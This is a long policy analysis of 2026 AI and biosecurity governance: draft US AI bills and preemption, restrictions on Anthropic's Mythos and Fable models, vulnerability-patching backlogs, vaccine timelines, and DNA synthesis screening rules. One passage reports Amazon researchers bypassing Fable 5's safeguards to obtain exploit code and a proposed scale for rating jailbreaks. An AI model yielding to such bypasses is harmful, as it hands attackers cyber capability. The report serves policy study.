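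Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October, would make it harder for the government to block a model. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarizes the main terms. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and AI companies could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control.

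In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) points out that the evaluators could certify themselves, which would encourage them to compete by offering cheap, undemanding audits. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a model. The court would not defer to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how a block would harm the developer, its users and the public. Hashim does consider the draft better than FRONTIER on company security and AI that automates AI research.

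The word "imminent" may cause trouble in both bills. A model that helps people make pathogens raises the risk a little each year it remains available, and the government probably won't know who will misuse it or when. A company could therefore argue that no particular attack is imminent. FRONTIER would handle this better, because its definition includes an "impending" risk and a court could overturn a final order only if it were arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to win the argument in court before it could stop the release.

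Neither proposal is close to becoming law. FRONTIER was still in committee in September (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that month that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) expects that only light regulation could survive President Trump's veto.

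### Whether federal law should override state law

In December 2025, Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they considered too burdensome. Members of Congress have since proposed overriding some of these laws by statute. An earlier draft of the legislation behind FRONTIER would have done so for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports. FRONTIER's override has no end date. It would stop states from imposing their own rules on AI developers about transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risks.

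The sponsors argue that one national standard would be clearer for companies than 50 state standards (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). That is a fair point about paperwork, but so far there are few such state laws. Hashim names three on frontier AI that a federal override would affect, in California, New York and Illinois, and New York deliberately copied much of California's.

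The effect on misuse depends mainly on whether the federal replacement would be stronger than state law. FRONTIER probably would be, since it adds licensed assessors and a power to stop a release, which California's SB 53 lacks. It would apparently override only state rules on transparency, audits and reporting, so states could still restrict a dangerous model directly. Anthropic's draft, by contrast, would prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. It would also never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for safe models, so only Congress could strengthen the rules.

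In June, Anthropic told Congress not to override state laws without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks (Sunil, 2026, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*). After safety advocates criticised the October draft, the company said the draft's language on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Amodei's November outline goes further than the draft because it would let the government block risky training runs.

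### Open-weight models and foreign developers

An attacker could use a model that these laws do not reach, although they do apply to some open-weight and foreign models. The AI Act covers any company that puts a model on the European market, wherever it is based, and its exemptions for open-source models do not apply to those with systemic risk. SB 53 counts making a model available for copying or modification as a release. But California would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no American business, and no regulator can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded.

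The thresholds for computing power leave a larger gap. A common estimate of the operations needed to train a language model is

6 × parameters used for each word fragment × number of fragments in the training data

A capable model can fall below both the EU's and California's computing thresholds. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight Chinese model from December 2024, used 37 billion parameters for each of the 14.8 trillion tokens (fragments of text) it was trained on. That implies about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's. Many newer models have used more computing power, but most of the specialised biological design tools that Epoch AI counted fall far below both thresholds.

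California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that the state may then need another law. FRONTIER would make it difficult to cover such models later, because the Commerce Department could raise the computing threshold but not lower it. As training becomes more efficient, more models with dangerous abilities will therefore fall outside the rules.

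An emergency order under FRONTIER would cover modified versions of a banned model and new models trained largely on its outputs. It would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly acted together with them, so anyone else who had already downloaded the model could keep using it.

The best reply to the objection is that governments can learn of a dangerous ability from frontier assessments before it spreads to open-weight models. With SB 53's confidential summaries, they could learn of it even before a model's release. But the law doesn't require the Office of Emergency Services to act on the summaries, and it lets the company that wrote the assessment decide, in good faith, how much danger to report.

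## Restricting the release of powerful models in 2026

A government that learns of a dangerous ability early can ask a company not to release the model to the public. In 2026 Anthropic voluntarily restricted one model, and the US government then restricted others. Both acted mainly because the models were good at hacking, so these cases are only indirect evidence about pathogens. But they provide evidence about how long a restriction keeps an ability scarce and what defenders manage to do in that time.

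### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

On 7 April, Anthropic announced that it would not make its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. The model had found thousands of serious software flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that attackers could use the same skill to break into systems, that the company had no safeguards good enough to stop them, and that other AI developers would soon have similar models. Anthropic therefore gave early access to organisations whose software many people depend on, so they could repair it first. The launch partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations also got the model.

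On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare. Its announcement, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), said the company had yet to develop the safeguards a general release would need. Anthropic released a public version a week later. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that the whole change of position took less than three months. Anthropic says it doubled the number of people working on cyber safeguards in the month before the launch.

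The June release consisted of two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 was available to everyone, and its classifiers blocked many requests about hacking and sensitive biology. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners.

President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) on 2 June, the day Glasswing expanded. Its stated reason is that advanced AI strengthens the country but also creates new national security concerns. The order directs the National Security Agency to set a threshold, using classified tests of hacking ability, above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Developers can then volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026)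 reports that a rejected draft from May would have allowed 90 days and that some industry officials wanted 14. Because the threshold is based on hacking ability, a model with alarming biological abilities but ordinary hacking skills would not qualify.

### The export-control order

Three days after Fable 5 came out, the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally govern the sale of sensitive goods and technology abroad, to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Anthropic had to shut off both models entirely because it could not reliably check its users' nationality and the ban included its own foreign employees. The department's letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

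The concern came from a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Rozenshtein (2026) gives two accounts of the dispute in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. David Sacks said the technique made a cyber weapon workable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the technique was narrow and exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find.

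Anthropic later tested that last claim. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model Anthropic tried could produce the same exploit code, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If so, the order gave defenders no extra time, because attackers could already get the same help elsewhere. Anthropic clearly stood to benefit from this result, but the government has not published evidence against it.

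The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, then lifted the controls, and both models returned on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases, and had promised the government earlier access to new models and faster warnings about ways around their safeguards. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick based the decision to lift the controls on a new evaluation of "diversion risks", the danger that the models would reach the wrong users.

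Anthropic also proposed a common scale for judging jailbreaks. It would score how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many harmful tasks it works for, how much effort an attack would still take, and how easily others could discover the jailbreak. Amazon's jailbreak would score low on the first measure, if Anthropic's tests are right.

### GPT-5.6 and the split between Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2

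Rozenshtein wrote on 15 June that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models from other companies. Eleven days later, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of organisations vetted by the government. *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (Stratfor, 2026) attributes this limit to pressure from the administration, apparently over the same security concerns. *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) concludes that the government had adopted a policy for the whole industry rather than singling out Anthropic.

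Anthropic kept the two-version approach for its November models. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same model with different safeguards, and security teams and life scientists can apply for the Mythos version. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company took this approach because the model's skills in cybersecurity and biology could help people carry out cyberattacks or make dangerous weapons. Ordinary users lose little performance on some tasks. On a test of scientific research, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 percent and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3 percent.

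The same page shows why such splits depend increasingly on classifiers. The publicly available Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.6 percent on a hacking test with its safeguards switched off, compared with 61.7 percent for Mythos 5.1, an earlier model restricted to vetted organisations. Restricting the strongest model therefore does little good unless the safeguards on the next tier down also hold.

### How long the head start lasts

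A restriction gives defenders time only until attackers can get the same ability from somewhere. The time gained is

earlier of R and O − D

where D is the date when defenders get the model, R is the date when attackers get the ability from that model, through release, theft or a failure of its safeguards, and O is the date when a comparable rival or open-weight model offers it. Once O has passed, keeping the original model restricted gains nothing more.

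In the earlier comparison, China's open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro was about six months behind the American frontier, measured from the date an American model first exceeded its benchmark score.

In October, Epoch AI estimated a lag of six to seven months for cybersecurity alone. A separate estimate is useful because a restriction usually concerns one or two skills, while a general benchmark score averages many.

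Nobody appears to have published such an estimate for biology. Someone could make a rough one by finding when an open-weight model first matched each closed model on the Virology Capabilities Test. But models that scored high on that test gave novices little measurable help in the laboratory, so the estimate would show how fast test performance spreads and might be a poor guide to practical danger.

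If the cybersecurity lag applied to Mythos Preview, its head start ended between early October and early November, or between early December and early January if the lag is counted from the release of Fable 5. In June, Anthropic forecast that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. Restricting a model may lengthen the lag, because rivals without access to it can't train on its answers. However, less than three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI had a model that the government considered worth restricting.

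### What defenders did with the time

Anthropic publishes a running count of the flaws its models find in open-source software, which anyone can inspect and volunteers often maintain. The table compares the May figures, which Openwall (2026) preserves, with those on the dashboard Anthropic (2026) updated in November.

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
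| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Reported flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported flaws not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reports patched doubled from 6 to 12 percent, but the backlog tripled. Over these 23 weeks, maintainers received about 150 reports a week and patched about 23. At that rate, they would need almost four years to clear the November backlog, even if no new reports arrived. Some of those reports will never need a patch, because the flaw is harmless in practice or someone else has already reported it.

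The security company VulnCheck counts far fewer fixes. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in the detailed ledger behind the dashboard, and only 15 new fixes since September. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) had already noted the discrepancy when the dashboard showed 421 fixes and the ledger 202. The true number may be closer to the dashboard's 629, since the ledger is updated infrequently and in bulk, but even that is a small part of what Anthropic reported.

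Neither count includes what companies repaired in their own products. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that outsiders can't see in the ledger when partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly fix their own software. These repairs appear to be numerous. Anthropic reported that by May, a release from the security company Palo Alto Networks had more than five times the usual number of patches. Microsoft expected its number of patches to keep growing for some time, and Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Some of this may not be due to Glasswing, because companies can also use other models to look for flaws. But large firms with paid engineers seem to have used the time much better than volunteer maintainers could.

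There is little evidence yet on whether these repairs prevented attacks. By early November, VulnCheck had attributed 442 of this year's publicly recorded flaws, or roughly 0.5 percent, to Anthropic. It knows of two that attackers have exploited. That is too few to show that the early warning helped, and many of the flaws have been public for only a short time.

### Why faster discovery does not mean faster repair

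When a model reports a possible software vulnerability, someone has to reproduce it, judge how serious it is and check that nobody has already reported it. The maintainer must then design a patch that doesn't break anything else, publish it, and wait for users to install it. Anthropic's models had reported 37,966 possible vulnerabilities by November, but the outside security firms Anthropic hired had reviewed only 6,376 of them, confirming 94 percent of those as real. Anthropic describes this human review as the bottleneck.

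Suppose that finding a flaw takes 10 days, and that checking it, repairing it and installing the patch take another 90. If AI made discovery instantaneous, the process would still take 90 days instead of 100. If AI found ten times as many flaws while the number of maintainers stayed the same, most flaws would take much longer than 90 days to patch.

Maintainers also tend to consider flaws less urgent than the models do. Among findings that both had rated, Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5 percent as high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3 percent that way. Overrated reports take attention from the dangerous ones. The developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, did not accept 19 of 34 published reports from an Anthropic scanner as vulnerabilities. In May, some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed time to design patches,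 according to an article reposted on longform.social.

Waiting to publish a flaw is risky because someone else may find and exploit it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that Anthropic's policy normally allows 90 days before it publishes the details, and that it plans to cut this to 30 days for serious flaws starting in January 2027. A shorter deadline may get large companies to fix flaws faster, but a volunteer with many flaws to fix may miss it, and attackers would then have a published description of an unfixed flaw.

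Better AI could ease some of these constraints. Many Glasswing partners already use Mythos Preview to write patches and check new code before release. If models also become reliable at judging severity and testing repairs, maintainers may need less time for each report.

### How long biological defences take

Defending people against a pathogen takes longer than patching software, and most of the delay comes from steps that AI can't do by computation alone. The fastest new vaccine so far was for Covid-19. The previous record was the mumps vaccine, which took about four years in the 1960s. Chinese scientists published the Covid-19 virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, the American company Moderna designed a vaccine within days, and the first volunteer received a dose of it in March. Britain authorised the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine on 2 December. Almost all the time between design and authorisation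 went into testing and manufacture.

Distributing the vaccines took longer still. Roughly half the world's population had completed a first course by January 2022, two years after the sequence appeared, but fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose by the end of 2021. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international fund for vaccine research, wants future vaccines to be ready for authorisation within 100 days of a new threat being discovered, a target that doesn't include the time needed to vaccinate the public.

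| Period | Approximate length |
|---|---|
| Lag of Kimi K3.1 Pro, by benchmark score | 6 months |
| Lag of open-weight models in cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Target for developing a vaccine against a new threat | 100 days |
| Covid-19 sequence to first authorisation in Britain | 11 months |
| Covid-19 sequence to vaccination of half the world | 2 years |

This comparison overstates the case for restriction. A software company can repair a flaw before anyone attacks because the model has already identified it. Vaccine developers usually cannot start on a vaccine for an engineered virus until they have its sequence, which may be after the outbreak begins. They can develop prototype vaccines for whole families of viruses in advance, but that work takes years and would be useful whether or not a company held back a model.

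Indoor air can be cleaned without knowing the pathogen, but the number of buildings is an obstacle. In 2020 the US Government Accountability Office estimated that about 36,000 American schools needed new or improved heating, ventilation and air-conditioning systems. At 100 schools a week, the work would take about seven years. Ultraviolet lamps that disinfect air may be quicker to install than new ducts, and portable filters are quicker still, but someone has to buy, place and maintain them in every room.

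In a few months, a government could therefore do little more than order protective masks, expand wastewater monitoring or buy filters for hospitals, provided that manufacturers had spare capacity. Scientists with early access could also use the restricted model to look for drugs. In the earlier example of an eight-year vulnerable period with a 1 percent yearly chance of attack, delaying the danger by three months lowers the total risk from 7.7 to 7.5 percent, and delaying it by seven months lowers it to 7.2 percent. Restricting every later model would not add these gains together, because the public's tools would stay a roughly constant number of months behind the best ones.

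Defending against pathogens has one advantage over securing software. A mask or an air filter works against many different pathogens without an expert approving each use, whereas open-source maintainers face thousands of separate flaws that each need an expert.

### What restriction costs

The June order cut off the defenders who were using Mythos 5 to find flaws. Selected US organisations waited two weeks to regain access and foreign partners waited longer, although older Anthropic models remained available to them. Rozenshtein also warns that a ban on foreign staff could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards. Fable 5's safeguards already blocked some requests that were probably benign, as a deliberate margin of safety. The new classifier had a lasting drawback, because it flagged more harmless requests during routine programming.

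Selective access leaves organisations that are not partners less protected. A hospital or small utility, for example, must wait for patches from its suppliers and cannot use the best model to examine its own systems. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* objects that people outside Silicon Valley and a small part of Washington have little say in who gets access. It adds that fascination with frontier models may distract from basic measures such as proper authentication. This second criticism seems fair, because an organisation with weak passwords can reduce its risk today without new AI.

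Concentrating dangerous knowledge in one company also makes that company a more attractive target for theft. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* notes that Mythos Preview greatly increased the incentive to steal Anthropic's model. A theft would end the defenders' head start over the thief, though not over the thief's rivals, and the defenders might not know it had happened.

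Restrictions may also push customers towards open-weight models, which no government can recall. According to an essay in Lawfare, Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2 percent of traffic in late 2024 on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, to about 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026. Price probably explains much of this shift, and OpenRouter's customers are not typical of all AI users. Still, a foreign business that lost Fable 5 overnight has a good reason to keep an alternative it can run itself.

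The legal basis for the June order remains doubtful. The Commerce Department did not publish the order, and Rozenshtein thinks the department probably relied on its power to impose an export licence on a company by letter, without public consultation. It had used that power to block sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model. Exported chips physically leave the country, whereas a user abroad who sends questions to Fable 5 never receives the model, which stays on the company's servers. Export rules have not traditionally covered remote use of software, which is why the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend them.

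The government could reply that access to a model is almost as good as possession, because a foreign laboratory can train its own model on the answers it receives. The Harvard Law Review considers this argument but finds that the existing rules favour Anthropic, since they do not treat merely potential access as a release of technology. Anthropic complied at once, and no court has decided the question.

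The executive order is just as unclear in practice. By its own terms, it does not authorise compulsory licensing, and Just Security argues that the president would have needed a statute to create such a system. Yet after Anthropic lost two models and OpenAI limited a third, developers could hardly regard cooperation as optional. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, called the result an "almost vibes-based system" in remarks quoted by PYMNTS, and complained that the government had not hired the experts such decisions require.

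The administration reportedly completed the voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). The framework is said to cover general-purpose models that match or exceed today's most advanced ones, a broader standard than the hacking test in the order. Until the government publishes the rules, security teams and vaccine researchers cannot know whether they will keep access to a model they rely on.

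## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Laboratories that need a particular piece of DNA or RNA usually order it from a specialist company. Screening those orders can stop an attacker no matter how fast AI develops, although AI may change what companies have to look for.

### How a company screens an order

DNA manufacturers make and ship molecules that match the genetic sequences customers send them. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, who heads one such company, Ansa Biotechnologies, describes the screening. Software compares each sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a "sequence of concern", a stretch of genetic code linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin, staff look into the customer, their institution and the intended use before deciding whether to fill the order.

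Many people have good reasons to order such sequences, for example to develop a diagnostic test, so a company that finds a match asks questions instead of automatically refusing the order. Gammack admits that the answers can require subjective judgement. Under American guidance, the company should report the order to the authorities if its staff can't settle their doubts.

Companies should also keep records. *Open Letter* (2026), published by the biotechnology magazine GEN, argues that records let investigators trace a threat that got past the first check, even if no single sequence looked suspicious. Customers may also be less inclined to place an order they know can be traced to them.

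### Where coverage is missing

Companies began screening orders voluntarily. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the practice to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus chemically, which showed how others might misuse gene synthesis. Private developers had built screening software by the mid-2000s. In 2009 several manufacturers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members follow a common procedure for checking sequences and customers.

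The consortium estimated in 2017 that its members had about 80 percent of the world's commercial gene synthesis capacity, according to the Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities*. Some companies outside the consortium may also screen orders, but no one requires them to. The market has also changed a good deal in the nine years since the estimate.

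Benchtop synthesisers are a second gap, because they make DNA in the customer's own laboratory and no outside company sees an order. Simple versions have existed since the 1980s, and newer ones make longer strands. When the Arms Control Association surveyed the rules in 2025, export controls were the only ones governments applied consistently to the machines, and some manufacturers had already broken those without realising it.

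### The federal framework and its replacement

The White House published a Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening in April 2024. *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from ASPR, the US government's health preparedness agency, explains that researchers with federal life-science funding would have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesis machines from companies that followed the framework. Everyone else was only encouraged to use it. Companies could declare their own compliance.

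The requirement was due to begin on 26 April 2025. On 5 May, President Trump told officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, in an order mainly about dangerous laboratory research. The 3 August deadline passed without a new version. In the meantime, the National Institutes of Health said it would follow the 2024 text, while other organisations stopped implementing it until they heard more.

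The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that also works on biological threats, sets out the main changes. Federally funded researchers must buy from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA), verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will write the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern and test the suppliers' screening, so the government will no longer rely on companies' own declarations.

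The policy is also stricter about benchtop machines. The 2024 framework covered their sale, whereas the new rules require the machines to block any job that an approved screening tool has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be barred from further funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. The rules take effect in stages and apply fully from October 2027.

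They still don't apply to privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. The Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* points out that the May 2025 order called for a strategy to cover work without federal money. The policy, however, says only that officials should encourage screening of all orders. A supplier with both kinds of customer may find it simplest to screen everyone, but one that sells only to private customers doesn't have that reason to screen.

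*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*, gives the reactions of three American biosecurity experts. Drew Endy of Stanford University considers it real progress that the government will now verify screening, but is not sure NIST will get the money to do so much work in so little time. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects the policy to make misuse harder and hopes it will push companies to screen all their customers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that the policy covers new benchtop machines but not older ones. The government encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange older machines but doesn't require it.

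### Congress and California

A statute could cover every buyer, and a later president could not revoke it without Congress. The U.S. Senate bill *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (S.3741) would require the secretary of commerce to write binding rules for gene synthesis security. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced it on 29 January. Cotton's office lists several DNA manufacturers among the bill's supporters, including Twist Bioscience, Integrated DNA Technologies and Ginkgo Bioworks.

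A bipartisan House bill on the same subject, H.R. 10197, followed on 31 August and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee (PolicySoup, *H.R. 10197*, 2026). Neither has become law, and little time remains before both lapse in January. NTI wants the sponsors to merge them into one bill for the new Congress that would cover every supplier, reseller and manufacturer of benchtop machines, including their sales abroad.

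A narrower bill, the *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* (Congressional Record, 2026), has got further. The House took it up on 20 July, and the Senate received it the next day. It would authorise $5 million a year for NIST's work on screening from 2027 to 2031, according to BillTrack50, a legislative tracking service. The money would help with the problem Endy raises, but Congress would still have to appropriate it.

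On 30 September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1864, which bars companies from making synthetic DNA, synthetic RNA or benchtop synthesis machines in California, or selling them to customers there, unless they follow the federal framework of September 2024. The law makes compulsory anything the framework says a company "should" do (GovBuddy, *AB 1864*, 2026).

| | Federal policy of November 2026 | California's AB 1864 |
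|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Researchers with federal life-science funding, and suppliers who want to sell to them | Companies that make synthetic DNA, RNA or benchtop machines in California or sell them there |
| Proof of compliance | NIST tests the screening | The company publishes its own declaration |
| Penalty | Loss of funding, and up to five years without eligibility | Up to $5,000 for each day of violation |
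| Start | In stages, fully from October 2027 | January 2027, with some duties from October 2027 |

The two sets of rules complement each other, since the federal rules have better checks and California's cover private buyers. But California's law relies solely on the 2024 version of a document that the White House has since replaced. Companies may therefore have to satisfy two standards, and only the legislature can update the state's. Tying the law to the 2024 version does protect California if a future administration weakens the federal rules.

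Enforcement may be the weaker part. A company in violation for a whole year would owe at most about $1.8 million, and only the attorney general can sue. Nobody has to test the company's screening, so the attorney general may not learn of a false declaration unless an employee, a competitor or an outside researcher reports it.

That design avoids an earlier obstacle. Newsom vetoed a screening bill in 2021 partly because the state would have had to set up and fund a new regulatory programme, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1864* (2026). He also questioned whether a patchwork of state and federal rules suited an international problem.

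### Rules outside the United States

A mandate in one country does not bind a supplier that sells only in others. Britain published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would require screening in the European Union. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) compares American policy with these efforts and with a parallel initiative in New Zealand.

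Hopkins suggests that American rules may spread screening abroad through trade, without a treaty. A European manufacturer that wants to sell to an American university would have to screen the university's orders, and would probably find it easier to run the same software on every order it receives. A company with no American customers would have little incentive to screen, and an attacker might well look for such a company.

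Governments have agreed on more controls for equipment. The Australia Group, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls, includes the more capable synthesisers and some related software on its control lists. These controls can stop a suspicious foreign buyer from getting a machine, but they don't cover what an owner makes with it.

### How well screening works

Researchers can measure whether companies recognise dangerous sequences and what they do with doubtful orders. NIST's *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences* reports results on both. No one can count the attacks that screening has prevented, because an attacker who gives up leaves no trace.

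NIST began monthly screening tests in August 2025. Each participating company gets 1,000 sequences and marks those it would flag. The score depends on 200 dangerous sequences that it should flag and 200 that it should let through, and the other 600 are ungraded. By July 2026 the median company caught 96.75 percent of the dangerous sequences, or all but six or seven of the 200, compared with a pass mark of 95 percent.

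These results are good, but they come from companies that chose to take part and knew it was a test. The median also doesn't show how the worst performers did, and the exercise doesn't examine how well companies check their customers.

Real orders are a harder test of screening. NIST regularly buys fragments of viral DNA to help laboratories detect diseases. In June 2025 it placed such an order with one company, which flagged it and asked for more information. NIST then sent the order to other companies. In nine of the twelve orders NIST describes, the company followed up in some way before supplying the DNA.

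Those three are not necessarily failures. NIST gives three possible reasons: the company did no screening, its software classified the sequences as safe, or it recognised NIST as a legitimate customer. Only the first is plainly a gap in coverage. A better experiment would use buyers the companies had no reason to trust, under legal supervision and with harmless material. Under the new federal policy, NIST is to run tests of this sort, probing suppliers as an adversary might.

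The protection that screening provides depends on both its coverage of the market and its accuracy. If companies with 80 percent of the market screened their orders and caught 97 percent of the dangerous ones, an attacker who picked a supplier at random, in proportion to market share, would be caught about 78 percent of the time. An attacker who knew which companies don't screen, and ordered from one of them, would not be caught.

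In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), who work at the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, therefore want policies and disclosures to protect against misuse by leaving attackers unsure which suppliers might let an order through. Their other targets for 2030 are that more than 80 percent of suppliers screen both orders and customers, that 90 percent correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests, and that DNA stays cheap and easy to buy for legitimate customers. The 80 percent target counts companies, whereas the consortium's 2017 estimate measured capacity. A few large manufacturers could account for most of the capacity while many small ones screened nothing.

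Even imperfect screening compares well with a modest slowdown of AI. In the earlier example of an eight-year vulnerable period, screening that stopped one attempt in ten would lower the total risk from 7.7 to 7.0 percent, while a five-month delay would lower it to 7.3 percent. Screening that stopped half of all attempts would lower the risk to 3.9 percent. These shares of attempts stopped are invented, and they would have to be shares of all attempts, including those that need no synthetic DNA.

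### Why people who disagree about AI agree on screening

On 3 June 2026 a large group of scientists, technologists and former officials sent legislators a letter calling for compulsory screening and record-keeping. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) and the Institute for Progress organised it. According to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), the signatories include the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, Nobel laureates, and leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA.

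The letter's signatories did not have to agree on how dangerous AI is. The letter calls the evidence on present-day biological risk "genuinely mixed" and points out that scientists and governments have recognized the case for screening for decades. Someone who thinks chatbots add almost nothing to the danger can still support screening, because it also applies to people who work without AI.

Screening also avoids the worst dispute about pacing, over what happens if the leader slows down and its rivals do not. An American DNA company that checks its orders gives China no advantage in AI. People who want faster AI have a further reason to support screening, because releasing a capable model is less dangerous if attackers can't easily obtain the DNA they need.

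Careful DNA suppliers also have a commercial reason to want a law that makes every supplier screen orders. Gammack complains that a supplier that skips the checks may win the orders a careful one turns down. Such a law would cost AI companies almost nothing because it applies to another industry. Their support for it is therefore weaker evidence of concern than support for limits on their own products would be, but that is no reason to doubt that the measure works.

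The agreement has produced results in California, where the Senate committee received no opposition to AB 1864 and the Assembly approved the final version 77 to 0. In Congress, S.3741 has not become law after ten months. The letter accepted that states might act first, but asked them to build on existing federal and industry guidelines to avoid conflicting laws.

### Cost, ways around and lists of known threats

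Screening takes staff time, delays some orders and occasionally loses a sale. Most of the work comes from false alarms. NIST's median scores imply that a typical company wrongly flags roughly 1 percent of the harmless test sequences. At that rate, a company with 100,000 harmless orders a year would have to review about 1,000 of them, which would take one employee about six months at an hour each. Ordinary orders may cause fewer false alarms than the test sequences, but a difficult customer check may take much longer than an hour.

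The pass mark allows far more false alarms than this. A company passes with an overall accuracy above 75 percent, so if NIST calculates accuracy over the 400 graded sequences, a company that catches every dangerous one could wrongly flag almost half of the harmless ones. Putting detection ahead of avoiding false alarms is sensible for security, but a small supplier with such a tool would spend much of its time on needless reviews. Esvelt also expects the federal policy to create a lot of work for biosafety officers at universities and other institutions.

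A more serious objection is that attackers can avoid screening. Foreign suppliers, older benchtop machines and privately funded purchases are at least partly outside the American rules, and Esvelt thinks a determined person could still get past checks on individual orders. Gronvall adds that there are many ways to alter DNA without ordering it from a manufacturer. The rules would also hardly affect a government with its own laboratories.

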